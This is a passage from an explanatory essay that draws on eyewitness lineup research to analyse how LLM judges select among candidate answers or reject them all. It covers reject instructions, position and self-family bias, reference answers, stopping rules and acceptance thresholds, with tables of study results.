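| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
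| GPT-5 nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling the models that possibly none of the options was correct reduced wrong choices for all six, by between 8 and 30 percentage points. Telling them to abstain when unsure had a much less consistent effect, and three of the six did slightly or clearly worse. A likely reason is that this instruction applies only when a model detects its own uncertainty, and a model can choose the closest option without any sign that it is wrong.

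The size of the penalty made almost no difference. When Kim and Jung changed it from half a point to two points, no model's rate moved by more than 1.5 percentage points. The range they tested was narrow, however. With a reward of 4 and a penalty of L, choosing an option pays whenever the model's probability of being right exceeds

L ÷ (4 + L)

A model should choose a candidate only if it is more than 11% sure under a penalty of 0.5, 20% under a penalty of 1 and 33% under a penalty of 2. A model that is fairly sure of its wrong choice should still make that choice under all three penalties. The penalty would have to be 36 to make a model abstain unless it is 90% sure. Kim and Jung also varied the penalty only alongside the strongest instruction, which already specifies when to abstain. So the result doesn't rule out an effect from a much larger penalty or from a penalty under a weaker instruction.

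Even with the best instruction, the models chose a wrong option on 9% to 46% of the questions they could reliably solve. GPT-5 and the small open model Qwen3-8B, which Kim and Jung tested only with that instruction, did so on 10.2% and 8.6%. The problem was worse outside mathematics. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved. Most of the commercial models ran with little or no reasoning, and stronger models have since appeared, so the percentages may overstate the problem for a leading model of late 2026.

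Kim and Jung let the models abstain only when the correct answer was missing, so a model that abstained every time would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how many correct choices models would lose because of the instruction. Clark raised the same question about witnesses, and a paired test would answer it.

### What to call the reject option

A model can work out the right answer, note in its working that it isn't listed, and still choose a wrong option. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* by reading models' written working. They gave five models 300 school-level arithmetic problems, each with five options, the last being "Something else". These are the results for four of the models when "Something else" was correct.

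| Model | All reasoning steps correct | Chose "Something else" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0% | 2.0% |

The three weaker models usually calculated the right number but then failed to reject the options. Song and colleagues report that models often picked the option closest to their own result, and some kept recalculating to make the result fit. This is a clear case of the witness's error, because the model had already found the correct answer when it chose the nearest match.

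Calling the option "None of the above" raised GPT-3.5's rate of correct rejection from 16.7% to 32.3%. With eleven options, the name hardly mattered, with rates of 11.3% and 12.0%. Song and colleagues tested the change only on GPT-3.5, which was already old in late 2024. The name also made little difference to Jev. A developer may as well use a clear name, but it won't make a judge that rarely rejects do so reliably.

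Having the model solve the problem first may do more. When GPT-3.5 judged proposed answers that were correct, its accuracy was 75.7% with "True or False" and 49.0% with "Yes or No". When it was told to solve the question first, its accuracy was 80.3% and 80.0%, so the wording made almost no difference.

A correct rejection doesn't prove that the model solved the problem, because a wrong result that matches none of the listed answers also leads it to choose "Something else". On 300 logic puzzles where "Something else" was the correct option, GPT-4o chose it 83.7% of the time, but its reasoning was fully correct in only 41.8% of cases. In at least 42% of the puzzles, it rejected the other options after making a mistake.

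### An administrator who doesn't know the suspect

The officer running a lineup can undo the effect of a careful warning. Wells and colleagues compare a lineup to an experiment in which the police test the hypothesis that their suspect is guilty. An experimenter who knows which result to expect can pass that expectation on to participants. An officer who knows which person is the suspect may, even without meaning to, press a hesitant witness to choose or ask only about the suspect's photograph.

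Wells and colleagues recommend double-blind lineups, in which neither the witness nor the person running the lineup knows which member is the suspect. In the National Academies slides, Steblay also recommends telling the witness that the person running the lineup doesn't know. A witness who knows this has less reason to look for hints.

In *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, Greathouse and Bull Kovera (2009) studied 234 pairs of witnesses and administrators, varying whether the administrator knew which person was the suspect, whether the instructions encouraged a pick, and whether the witness saw the photographs together or one at a time. The administrator's knowledge increased picks of the suspect most when the instructions encouraged a pick and the photographs appeared together. A witness who feels obliged to choose but can't decide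 between several faces is presumably the easiest to steer.

For a language-model judge, the administrator is the program that writes the prompt. It can reveal which answer the developer expects to win, for example by labeling one candidate "current system" and another "baseline", or by formatting one more carefully. By analogy with lineups, the program should give all candidates neutral labels and the same formatting, and it should shuffle them because order also affects judges' choices.

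### Hiding who wrote the answer

Removing labels doesn't fully hide where an answer came from. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family (a series of related models from one developer). Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts. They compared every pair in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge compared answers it wrote itself.

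This kind of favouritism is easy to mismeasure, because a strong model family wins often whoever the judge is. The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points compared with the other three judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average support of 62.0%, where 50% would be neutral, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% on average and Yi's 42.1%. Comparing each judge's figure only with 50% would make Qwen look biased and Yi look fair.

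Measured this way, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The preference remained when Awuni and colleagues accounted for answer length, measured quality and, for a subset, the verdicts of human raters. The models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

Familiar wording seems to explain part of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues included this difference in probability in their statistical model, the estimated family preference shrank by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. If it did, deleting the author's name won't remove the cue, which is in the answer's wording. Choosing a judge from a family that wrote none of the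 candidates is a better safeguard.

### Other people's opinions and the stakes

Developers often know how many of the generated answers agree. That number is useful evidence, and some selection rules combine it with a judge's rankings. But a judge that is told seven of eight attempts gave the same answer may endorse the majority for that reason. If the system then adds the count to the judge's verdict, it uses the same evidence twice. When the generator keeps getting a question wrong in the same way, the count and the verdict would both favour the same wrong answer.

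Leaving the count out of the prompt is not enough to hide it, because a judge given eight candidates can still detect that five are identical. The developer can merge duplicates before judging and add the count back afterwards.

Police have long tried to keep witnesses' opinions separate for a similar reason. Wells and colleagues describe a 1967 checklist for police in Clark County, Nevada, that barred witnesses from discussing a lineup until all of them had viewed it. A witness who picks the wrong person can also become more confident after hearing that another witness picked the same person.

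A judge that sees another judge's verdict can still look like a separate check while catching fewer errors. Suppose two judges each accept a wrong answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both accept it 1% of the time. If the second judge sees the first one's verdict and copies it half the time, but otherwise decides independently, both accept the wrong answer 5.5% of the time.

The consequences of a verdict can influence a witness as well. *Consequentiality and Eyewitness Person Identification* (Foster, Libkuman and colleagues, 1994) describes an earlier experiment in which Malpass, Devine and a colleague staged an act of vandalism and told witnesses how severely the offender was likely to be punished. When the likely punishment was severe, 83% of witnesses tried to identify someone, compared with 26% when it was trivial. These figures measure willingness to pick, not accuracy,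 so many of the extra picks may have been correct.

Higher stakes don't always do harm. Foster and colleagues reviewed six earlier comparisons and found that, in all of them, people who believed a crime was real tended to pick someone more often when the culprit was present and less often when he was absent than people who knew it was staged. Only one of the differences was statistically significant. In their own experiment, they told half of 356 students that a filmed bank robbery was real and that their choices could affect a trial. This affected men's picks more than women's.

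The penalties in Kim and Jung's experiment are a mild version of telling a model what its verdict will cause, and changing them had very little effect. A judge might react differently to "a patient will receive this answer" than to a score in a prompt. Since it is hard to predict in which direction its verdicts would shift, it seems safer to leave the stakes out of the prompt and let the developer account for them when deciding how much evidence to require.

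### Giving the judge something to compare with

The judge should be given some information, most obviously a correct reference answer. The nearest police equivalent would be handing the witness a photograph of the culprit. The judge can compare each candidate with the reference and reject them all if none matches, so it can make an absolute judgement even on a problem it couldn't have solved.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the benefit on 500 pairs of correct and false answers to factual questions. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and the share of correct answers it accepts. Guessing gives 0.5.

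| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 |
| Background passage | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 |

Kumar and colleagues treated this test as exploratory, but two repeats gave nearly the same result for the reference, 0.922 and 0.920. Part of the gain is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and so is easy to accept. Rejecting wrong answers is a fairer test, and there the reference had a smaller advantage over the background passage. The judge rejected 85.0% of wrong answers with the passage and 88.2% with the reference, so it still accepted nearly 12% of them with the correct answer in the prompt.

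A developer has reference answers for training questions and test sets, but not for a user's new question. The system may still have source material for that question. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its retrieved passages didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three runs. When the judge could also see the passages, it found a price range in one of them and rejected the reply.

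Across 1,100 claims, three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Supplying the document improved accuracy far more than using a more expensive judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. But the document has to match the question. When Kumar and colleagues supplied the source for a different question instead, false complaints about error-free answers rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer.

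More surprisingly, the judge did better on the factual questions when it was given the answer without the question. It rejected 54% of the correct answers when given both, but only 20% when given the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer and mark down anything different. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in wording. But it points to a risk in asking a judge to solve a problem first, since the judge may then grade correct answers against its own wrong solution.

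### When a reference misleads

A reference can make a judge less reliable when a question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues also had a judge look for factual errors in news summaries. It scored 0.769 when given the original article, but 0.618 when also given a correct human-written summary as a reference. The share of correct sentences it rejected rose from 31% to 70%. With the reference summary alone, it scored 0.552, slightly below its 0.565 with neither text.

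Two accurate summaries of an article can include different facts. A judge that treats one as the standard will mark true sentences as unsupported if their facts appear only in the other. The same would happen with the causal-reasoning problems that Vaidya and colleagues used. For such tasks, a program that checks whether an answer meets the requirements is a better standard than any single example.

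A judge may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference they were given. The table shows how often five judges followed this instruction on science questions when the false reference was a randomly chosen answer of the same type.

| Judge | True reference | False reference |
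|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The weaker judges often rejected an answer that matched the false reference, apparently because it conflicted with their own knowledge. A more forceful instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points with these random replacements but reduced the drop when the false reference was plausible.

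A judge that overrides a false reference is, in one sense, correcting a mistake, but it may also override a true reference when its own belief is wrong. Lee and colleagues tested this on questions that each judge had answered incorrectly. They compared its grading under the true reference with its grading when its own wrong answer served as the reference. The judges were about equally accurate either way, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they may have held those mistaken beliefs only weakly, and a confident error could still be harder to correct with a reference.

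## Showing the candidates together or one at a time

A warning that the culprit may be absent doesn't stop a witness from comparing faces. In an ordinary lineup, which researchers call simultaneous, the witness sees all the faces at once. In 1985, the psychologists Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells tried to prevent this comparison with the sequential lineup, in which the witness sees one face at a time.

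1. The officer says that the culprit may or may not appear, and doesn't reveal how many photographs there are.
2. The witness looks at one photograph and says whether it shows the culprit.
3. After a "no", the officer removes the photograph and shows the next. The witness can't return to an earlier one.
4. If there is a stopping rule, the first "yes" ends the lineup. Otherwise the witness goes on to see the rest.
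5. A witness who says "no" to every photograph has rejected the lineup.

Lindsay and Wells expected witnesses who saw the faces one at a time to judge each face against memory, because they couldn't know whether a closer match was still to come. *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* (Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of Lindsay and Wells's first experiment. When faces were shown one at a time instead of together, correct identifications fell from 58% to 50%, a difference that chance could explain, and false identifications of the innocent suspect fell from 43% to 17%.

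Accounts differ on whether the original procedure had a stopping rule. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) describes it as ending at the first "yes", but *Reduction of False Convictions through Improved Identification Procedures* (Steblay, 2012) describes it as continuing to the last photograph whatever the witness says. Steblay knew of no police force that used a stopping rule, because detectives want to know how a witness who picks an early filler would have reacted to the suspect.

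### Fewer identifications of both kinds

Steblay's report summarises a review that Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Wells published in 2011. The review combined 72 tests from 23 laboratories, with 13,143 witnesses, though not every test supplied every figure. Its stricter subset contains 27 published tests that randomly assigned adult witnesses to all four combinations of lineup type and culprit presence.

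| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| **All tests** | | |
| Culprit present: picks the culprit | 52% | 38% |
| Culprit absent: picks anyone | 57% | 36% |
| Culprit absent: picks an innocent suspect who looks like him | 25% | 13% |
| **Stricter subset** | | |
| Culprit present: picks the culprit | 52% | 44% |
| Culprit absent: picks anyone | 54% | 32% |
| Culprit absent: picks an innocent suspect who looks like him | 28% | 15% |

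Witnesses who saw the faces one at a time identified fewer innocent people but also fewer culprits. Steblay weighed these effects using the diagnosticity ratio, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false identifications of an innocent suspect. In the stricter subset, the ratio was 7.72 for sequential lineups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones. When the innocent suspect looked like the culprit, the ratios were 2.94 and 1.86. On this measure, a suspect identification from a sequential lineup is stronger evidence of guilt. Such results helped persuade about 30% of US jurisdictions, as well as police in Canada and the United Kingdom, to adopt some form of sequential lineup.

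### A ratio that rises with caution

Gronlund and colleagues explain what is wrong with the ratio of hits to false alarms by imagining an exam in which students may leave questions blank. One group loses 1 point for each wrong answer and the other loses 10. The first group has a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. The second group, afraid of the penalty, has rates of 48% and 2%. Both groups have a d′ of 2.0, so they know the material equally well, but the ratio is about 6 for the first group and 24 for the second.

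The same thing happens within a single group of witnesses if the police count only the more confident identifications. These figures come from a model in which memory stays the same throughout.

| Identifications counted | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 37% | 2% | 18.5 |
| High or medium confidence | 50% | 6% | 8.3 |
| Any confidence | 63% | 15% | 4.2 |

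A police force that wants a higher ratio of correct to false identifications could therefore keep simultaneous lineups and disregard hesitant witnesses. A researcher who claims that sequential lineups are better has to show that witnesses identify more guilty suspects in them at the same rate of false identifications.

The averages in Steblay's stricter subset don't clearly show that. If false picks are spread evenly over six lineup members, d′ is about 1.39 for simultaneous lineups and 1.46 for sequential ones, while c rises from about 0.65 to 0.88. The two formats therefore differ mostly in how cautious witnesses are.

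Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis compares procedures across all levels of caution. The researcher plots each row of a table like the one above as a point, with false identifications on the horizontal axis and correct ones on the vertical axis, and joins the points into a curve. A procedure whose curve lies above another's gives more correct identifications at any given rate of false ones. The area under the curve summarises a procedure's performance in one number. An innocent suspect in a fair lineup of six attracts at most a sixth of the picks, so researchers usually measure only the left-hand part of the area.

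Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, were the first to compare the two lineups in this way. They concluded from three experiments that the sequential lineup appeared to be worse at separating guilty suspects from innocent ones, though Kaesler and colleagues count only one of the three as showing an advantage for simultaneous lineups. Some later studies also found that simultaneous lineups were better, and others found no difference. According to Wixted and Mickes, every statistically significant difference has favoured the simultaneous lineup.

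### Features that every face shares

Wixted and Mickes (2014) proposed diagnostic-feature-detection theory to explain why seeing the faces together might help. Suppose the witness remembers a young man with dark hair and a narrow chin. The police choose fillers who fit the description, so everyone in the lineup is young and dark-haired. These features make every face seem familiar but don't help the witness pick out the culprit. A witness who sees all six faces together can notice what they share, ignore it and concentrate on the chins. When the faces appear one at a time, the witness sees the first without knowing which features the others will share, and may give the hair too much weight.

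Comparison is useful under this theory, whereas Lindsay and Wells saw it as the source of the error. The theory also predicts that witnesses get better at telling faces apart as a sequential lineup goes on, because they have seen more of the other members.

Kaesler and colleagues tested the theory with 589 participants, who watched a short video of a woman and then saw six photographs, either together or one at a time with a stopping rule. They fitted a separate statistical model to each procedure. The criterion in the table is how strongly a face must match the participant's memory to be picked, measured in standard deviations above the average match for innocent faces.

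| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: picks the culprit | 71% | 58% |
| Culprit absent: picks anyone | 57% | 43% |
| Estimated sensitivity | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Estimated criterion | 1.16 | 1.41 |

Sensitivity was practically the same for both lineups, and only the criterion differed significantly. But if we count a sixth of the false picks as picks of an innocent suspect, the diagnosticity ratio is higher for the sequential lineup, at about 8.1, than for the simultaneous one, at about 7.5.

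Kaesler and colleagues also reanalysed 22 older studies with 3,871 participants and eight newer ones with 6,453, and again found little or no difference in sensitivity. They acknowledge that they could have missed a small advantage. One difference was in the direction the theory predicts, with sensitivity of 1.58 for the first photograph of a sequential lineup and 1.98 for the simultaneous lineup. But only 28 participants saw the culprit first, and the difference could be due to chance.

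In all the experiments that Winter and colleagues analysed with the two-high-threshold model, witnesses were slightly more likely to detect the culprit in a simultaneous lineup than in a sequential one. Given this and the ROC studies, I think simultaneous lineups probably have a small advantage or none. Little support remains for the claim that showing faces one at a time improves a witness's ability to recognise the culprit.

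### Objections to ROC analysis

Some researchers don't accept ROC analysis as the way to settle the question. One objection, which *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* repeats, is that the usual curves treat a filler pick and a rejection as the same response. Critics raised the same objection to calculating d′ from suspect picks. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, reply that the diagnosticity ratio discards the same information. That is a good defence against supporters of the ratio, but it doesn't answer researchers who prefer models that use all three responses.

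The psychologist James Lampinen raised another objection. He simulated witnesses who saw either one suspect alone or six faces, and the two groups' curves differed even though their memories were equally good. Rotello and Chen repeated the simulation and found the curves almost indistinguishable where false identifications were rare, which is the part that matters most to courts.

Courts also need to know how likely an identified suspect is to be guilty, and the ratio bears directly on that. But that likelihood depends on how often the police suspect the right person and how cautious the witness is, as well as the lineup procedure. The ratio can therefore help a court weigh one identification, but it doesn't establish which lineup the police should use.

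ROC curves are also a poor guide to how witnesses decide. Rotello and Chen simulated some witnesses who picked the strongest match if it was above a cut-off, and others who also required that match to beat the runner-up by a small margin. The two groups' curves were essentially identical, so an ROC advantage for simultaneous lineups doesn't show that witnesses are making relative judgements.

The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) called the understanding of how to improve identifications "imperfect and evolving". *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018) reports that the report's committee endorsed ROC analysis as an improvement on the diagnosticity ratio.

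### What a stopping rule costs

The stopping rule creates a separate problem, which also affects a program that checks candidate answers in turn and returns the first one it accepts. Suppose there are six candidates and the correct one is in a random position. The judge accepts the correct answer with probability 0.9 and each wrong answer with probability 0.1.

The judge reaches the correct answer only if it has turned down every wrong answer before it. If the correct answer comes first, the judge returns it 90% of the time. If it comes last, the judge must first reject five wrong answers, and the figure is 0.9 × 0.9⁵, or 53%. In general, with acceptance probabilities a for the correct answer and f for a wrong one, the average over all n positions is

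a × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ] ÷ (n × f)

which is 0.9 × 0.469 ÷ 0.6, or about 70%. The judge returns a wrong answer about 24% of the time and rejects everything about 6% of the time.

Checking all six and choosing at random among the accepted ones gives the same 70%. The judge does better only if it compares the accepted answers and keeps the strongest. The table shows how much this helps a judge with a fixed sensitivity, d′ = 2.56, as its criterion becomes more lenient. The values hold if the evidence follows bell curves of equal width.

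| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Correct answer returned: first acceptance | Correct answer returned: strongest acceptance | Answer absent: wrong answer returned by either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69% | 66% | 68% | 11% |
| 5% | 82% | 72% | 79% | 26% |
| 10% | 90% | 70% | 84% | 47% |
| 30% | 98% | 48% | 88% | 88% |

Under the stopping rule, a judge that becomes too lenient returns fewer correct answers, because it accepts a wrong one before reaching the right one. Rotello and Chen found the same effect in simulated witnesses. When the simulated witnesses instead saw every photograph and kept the strongest "yes", the sequential lineup gave the same ROC curve as the simultaneous one. Part of the apparent weakness of sequential lineups may therefore come from the stopping rule.

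A developer's only reason to stop at the first acceptance is to save computation, but removing this stopping rule does not help with answer-absent sets, as the last column shows.

### Separate scores and direct comparisons

Pointwise and pairwise judging are the nearest language-model equivalents of sequential and simultaneous lineups. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested both on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In the main test, GPT-5 gave a score from 0 to 100 to each of four answers per prompt, across 5,000 prompts. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied.

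Landesberg measured the judge by recovery, which is the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves. A judge that always picks the best answer has a recovery of 100%, and GPT-5 had 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

GPT-5 then compared 7,000 pairs of answers directly, with a tie allowed.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
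|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores were tied although the reference ratings favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these ties and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't reflect. These figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The advantage of direct comparison also didn't always hold in stricter tests with four candidates.

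Scoring answers separately may still be the better way to tell whether a whole set is bad. GPT-5 was better at telling a good set from a poor one than at ranking the answers within a set. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation was between prompts, 74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference ratings. Together, these figures give a correlation of about 0.53 between GPT-5's average score for a set and the average reference rating.

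Landesberg treats this as a warning, since a developer who sees the overall correlation may expect the judge to select well. The same result is encouraging for a reject option, because rejecting a set requires this kind of judgement. But the support is limited, because the reference ratings measured the quality of chat responses, and a set of fluent wrong answers might still get high scores.

Direct comparison can also draw attention to the wrong differences, as Remeli and Hardt found with repeated text. Two wrong answers shown side by side nearly always differ in some such way.

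### The order of the candidates

Showing candidates one at a time gives their order more influence, and a stopping rule makes this worse. In *Line-Up Image Position in Simultaneous and Sequential Line-Ups*, Nyman, Antfolk and colleagues (2020) tested 1,588 participants aged 6 to 77, who saw four people at distances of up to 110 metres. In sequential lineups, children under 12 and adults aged 60 and over tended to pick the first photograph. In every age group, this tendency grew as the distance increased and memory presumably became weaker. In simultaneous lineups, participants had only a weak preference for the top row.

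Nyman and colleagues also describe earlier findings that witnesses are less likely to identify the culprit if a close look-alike comes first, and that witnesses become less cautious towards the end of a sequential lineup. Some of this drop in caution may occur only when witnesses know how many photographs remain, which is a reason not to tell them.

A developer can avoid these effects by judging each answer in a fresh run, but in a comparison one answer has to come first. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, measured how often the judge preferred the answer shown first. GPT-5 mini chose the first answer 32% to 36% of the time, depending on the task, when it compared answers by GPT-5.2, but 68% of the time when it compared answers by Qwen3-8B to problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. Because the judge's bias changed direction, a fixed correction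 for position wouldn't work. Guan and Du ran each comparison in both orders and trusted the verdict only if it stayed the same.

With a longer list, position bias seems to be worst in weak judges. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports a test of models on five-option questions about videos. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model from 2024, chose option A up to 8 percentage points more often than A was correct. When given the fewest video frames, it chose option E 13.4% of the time, although E was correct 23.4% of the time. Every capable model chose A at a rate within 1.4 points of how often A was correct. A judge with little idea of the answer may choose by position, so a developer should test for order effects on hard sets as well as easy ones.

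### A tournament that always has a winner

Guan and Du used a knockout tournament to choose among eight answers. In each match, five judge prompts each compared two answers on a different aspect, such as logical soundness or mistakes. Guan and Du also let a judge report no preference, because both answers might be right or both wrong. The answer with more votes advanced. If the votes were tied, or if all five judges had no preference, the program chose at random.

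The tournament did best in 14 of 15 combinations of task and answering model. But comparison was only part of the reason, as these accuracies for GPT-5.2 on two sets of competition mathematics problems show.

| Method | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject each answer separately, on five aspects | 78.0% | 36.6% |
| Compare answers, asking five times which is better | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| Compare answers on five aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% |

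Comparing answers with a general question did worse than judging them separately with specific questions. Comparison did better only when both methods used the specific questions, and on HMMT the gain was small enough to be due to chance. A developer who replaces scores with a general "which is better?" may therefore lose accuracy.

Choosing at random after five verdicts of "no preference" also ignores a possible sign that both answers are wrong. After such a match, the developer could ask the judge whether either answer is acceptable.

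The loss could matter a great deal on hard problems. In a larger run with 16 answers per problem, GPT-5.2 produced no correct answer to 57.0% of the HMMT problems. The tournament failed to select an available correct answer on only 1.1%, but the system still returned a wrong answer to more than half the problems. In a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 72.0% had no correct candidate.

### Solving the problem before seeing the candidates

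When a judge picks the right answer, it may have recognised it among the candidates or worked it out independently. *Selecting or Solving?* separates these two possibilities by running the same judge twice, once with the candidates and once without them. A Qwen model first wrote eight answers to each of 1,837 six-option questions about videos. At least one of the eight answers was correct for 78.8% of the questions, and a majority vote was right for 58.9%.

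| Judge | Alone | With the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% |

Phi gained the most from the candidates but still did worse than the majority vote. Muse, a Meta model, beat the vote mainly because it could answer the questions without help. On another set of questions, it was right 87.2% of the time with the candidates and about 1 percentage point more often without them. The developer could have asked Muse directly.

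These tests used ordinary scoring, which gives a judge credit for choosing the correct option even if none of the eight candidate answers contained it. Depending on the judge, between less than 1% and about 13% of choices matched none of the candidates. Such choices are a nuisance when the goal is to select a candidate, but they are the right response when no candidate is correct, because the judge has declined them all.

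A developer could use this deliberately by having the judge solve the problem before it sees any candidate. The system then compares the judge's solution with the candidates and rejects them all if none matches. This procedure resembles taking a witness's description before the lineup. It also prevents the judge from adjusting its calculation to fit an option, as some models did in the study by Song and colleagues.

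Suppose a judge solves 60% of problems by itself. In an answer-absent set, a correct solution can't match any candidate, so the system accepts a wrong answer only when the judge's own solution is wrong and matches a candidate. If half of its wrong solutions match one, the system accepts a wrong answer in 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of these sets. But answer-absent sets mostly come from hard problems. If the judge solves only 20% of those problems and 70% of its wrong solutions match a candidate, the rate rises to 56%.

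The second case is more likely when the judge and the generator share misconceptions, which is another reason to choose a judge from a different model family. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or options. Two correct proofs may have little in common, so a judge that has its own solution may reject a correct proof that takes a different route.

Relying on the judge's solution alone would also waste what the candidates can contribute. Phi was right 19 percentage points more often with the candidates than without them. It seems better to have the judge choose among the candidates and use its own solution as a check.

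### Compare first, then check the winner

These results suggest a two-stage procedure. The judge first compares the candidates and chooses one. In a fresh run, a judge then sees only the question and the chosen candidate, and decides whether to accept it. If the judge rejects it, the system reports that it has no acceptable answer.

Eyewitness researchers have tried something similar to help children reject lineups without the culprit. Nyman and colleagues mention an elimination round, in which the child first narrows the lineup to one face.

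If the second stage relies on the same evidence as the comparison, the risk of a false acceptance still grows with the number of candidates, even though the judge makes only one accept-or-reject decision. The judge chose the winner because it looked better than the others, so it will pass whenever any of the candidates would have passed. With six wrong answers and an error rate of 10% for each, the risk is 47%, the same as if the judge had checked all six. It would be 10% if the winner were a typical wrong answer.

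The table uses the judge from the stopping-rule example. "New evidence" means that the check makes errors unrelated to those of the comparison.

| Procedure with six candidates | Answer present: correct answer returned | Answer absent: wrong answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first answer accepted | 70% | 47% |
| Compare, then check the winner on the same evidence | 84% | 47% |
| Compare, then check the winner on new evidence | 79% | 10% |

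A real check will fall somewhere between the last two rows. Running code, consulting a source document or comparing the winner with a solution the judge wrote beforehand should move it towards the last row. Asking the same model again whether its choice is correct may add very little. The checking prompt shouldn't mention that the answer won a comparison, since that would reveal the first verdict to the second judge.

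The evidence for the design is indirect. Landesberg supports each stage separately, since direct comparison was better at choosing within a set and separate scores were better at telling good sets from poor ones. In its native true/false format, Jev also rejected wrong answers that it accepted from a menu. None of these experiments combined the two stages, so a developer should test the whole procedure on paired sets with and without a correct answer. The developer should measure the check's error rate on wrong answers that have already won a comparison, because randomly chosen wrong answers will probably give too low a rate.

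## Setting a standard that every candidate can fail

A judge that checks the winner of a comparison needs a standard for accepting it. How strict that standard should be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often a candidate set contains a correct answer.

### When an answer is worth accepting

Suppose accepting a correct answer gains V points, accepting a wrong one costs C points, and rejecting the whole set scores zero. If the best candidate is correct with probability p, accepting it scores on average

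pV − (1 − p)C

This is above zero only when

p > C ÷ (V + C)

Under this rule, Kim and Jung's usual scoring, V = 4 and C = 1, gives a standard of 20%. This might suit a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer will test anyway. With V = 1 and C = 4, an answer has to be more than 80% likely to be correct, which might suit a system that answers questions about drug doses. An answer with an even chance of being correct gains 1.5 points on average under the first scoring and loses 1.5 under the second. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, roughly Blackstone's ratio, the standard rises to 91%.

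Rejection usually has a downside. If a person has to answer every rejected question, and each one subtracts K points, the standard falls to (C − K) ÷ (V + C). With V = 1, C = 4 and K = 1, the standard is 60% instead of 80%.

The rule needs a probability, and many judges don't supply a usable one. Reward models trained only on comparisons have no fixed zero point. Even Jev, which returns probabilities, did much better with a tuned cut-off than with its original rule.

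### An acceptance means less when coverage is low

A hypothetical judge accepts the correct answer in 90% of answer-present sets and never picks a wrong one there. In answer-absent sets, it accepts a candidate 20% of the time. The table shows its results on 1,000 questions as coverage falls.

| Coverage | Correct acceptances | False acceptances | Share of acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
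| 90% | 810 | 20 | 98% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 23% | 207 | 154 | 57% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 33% |

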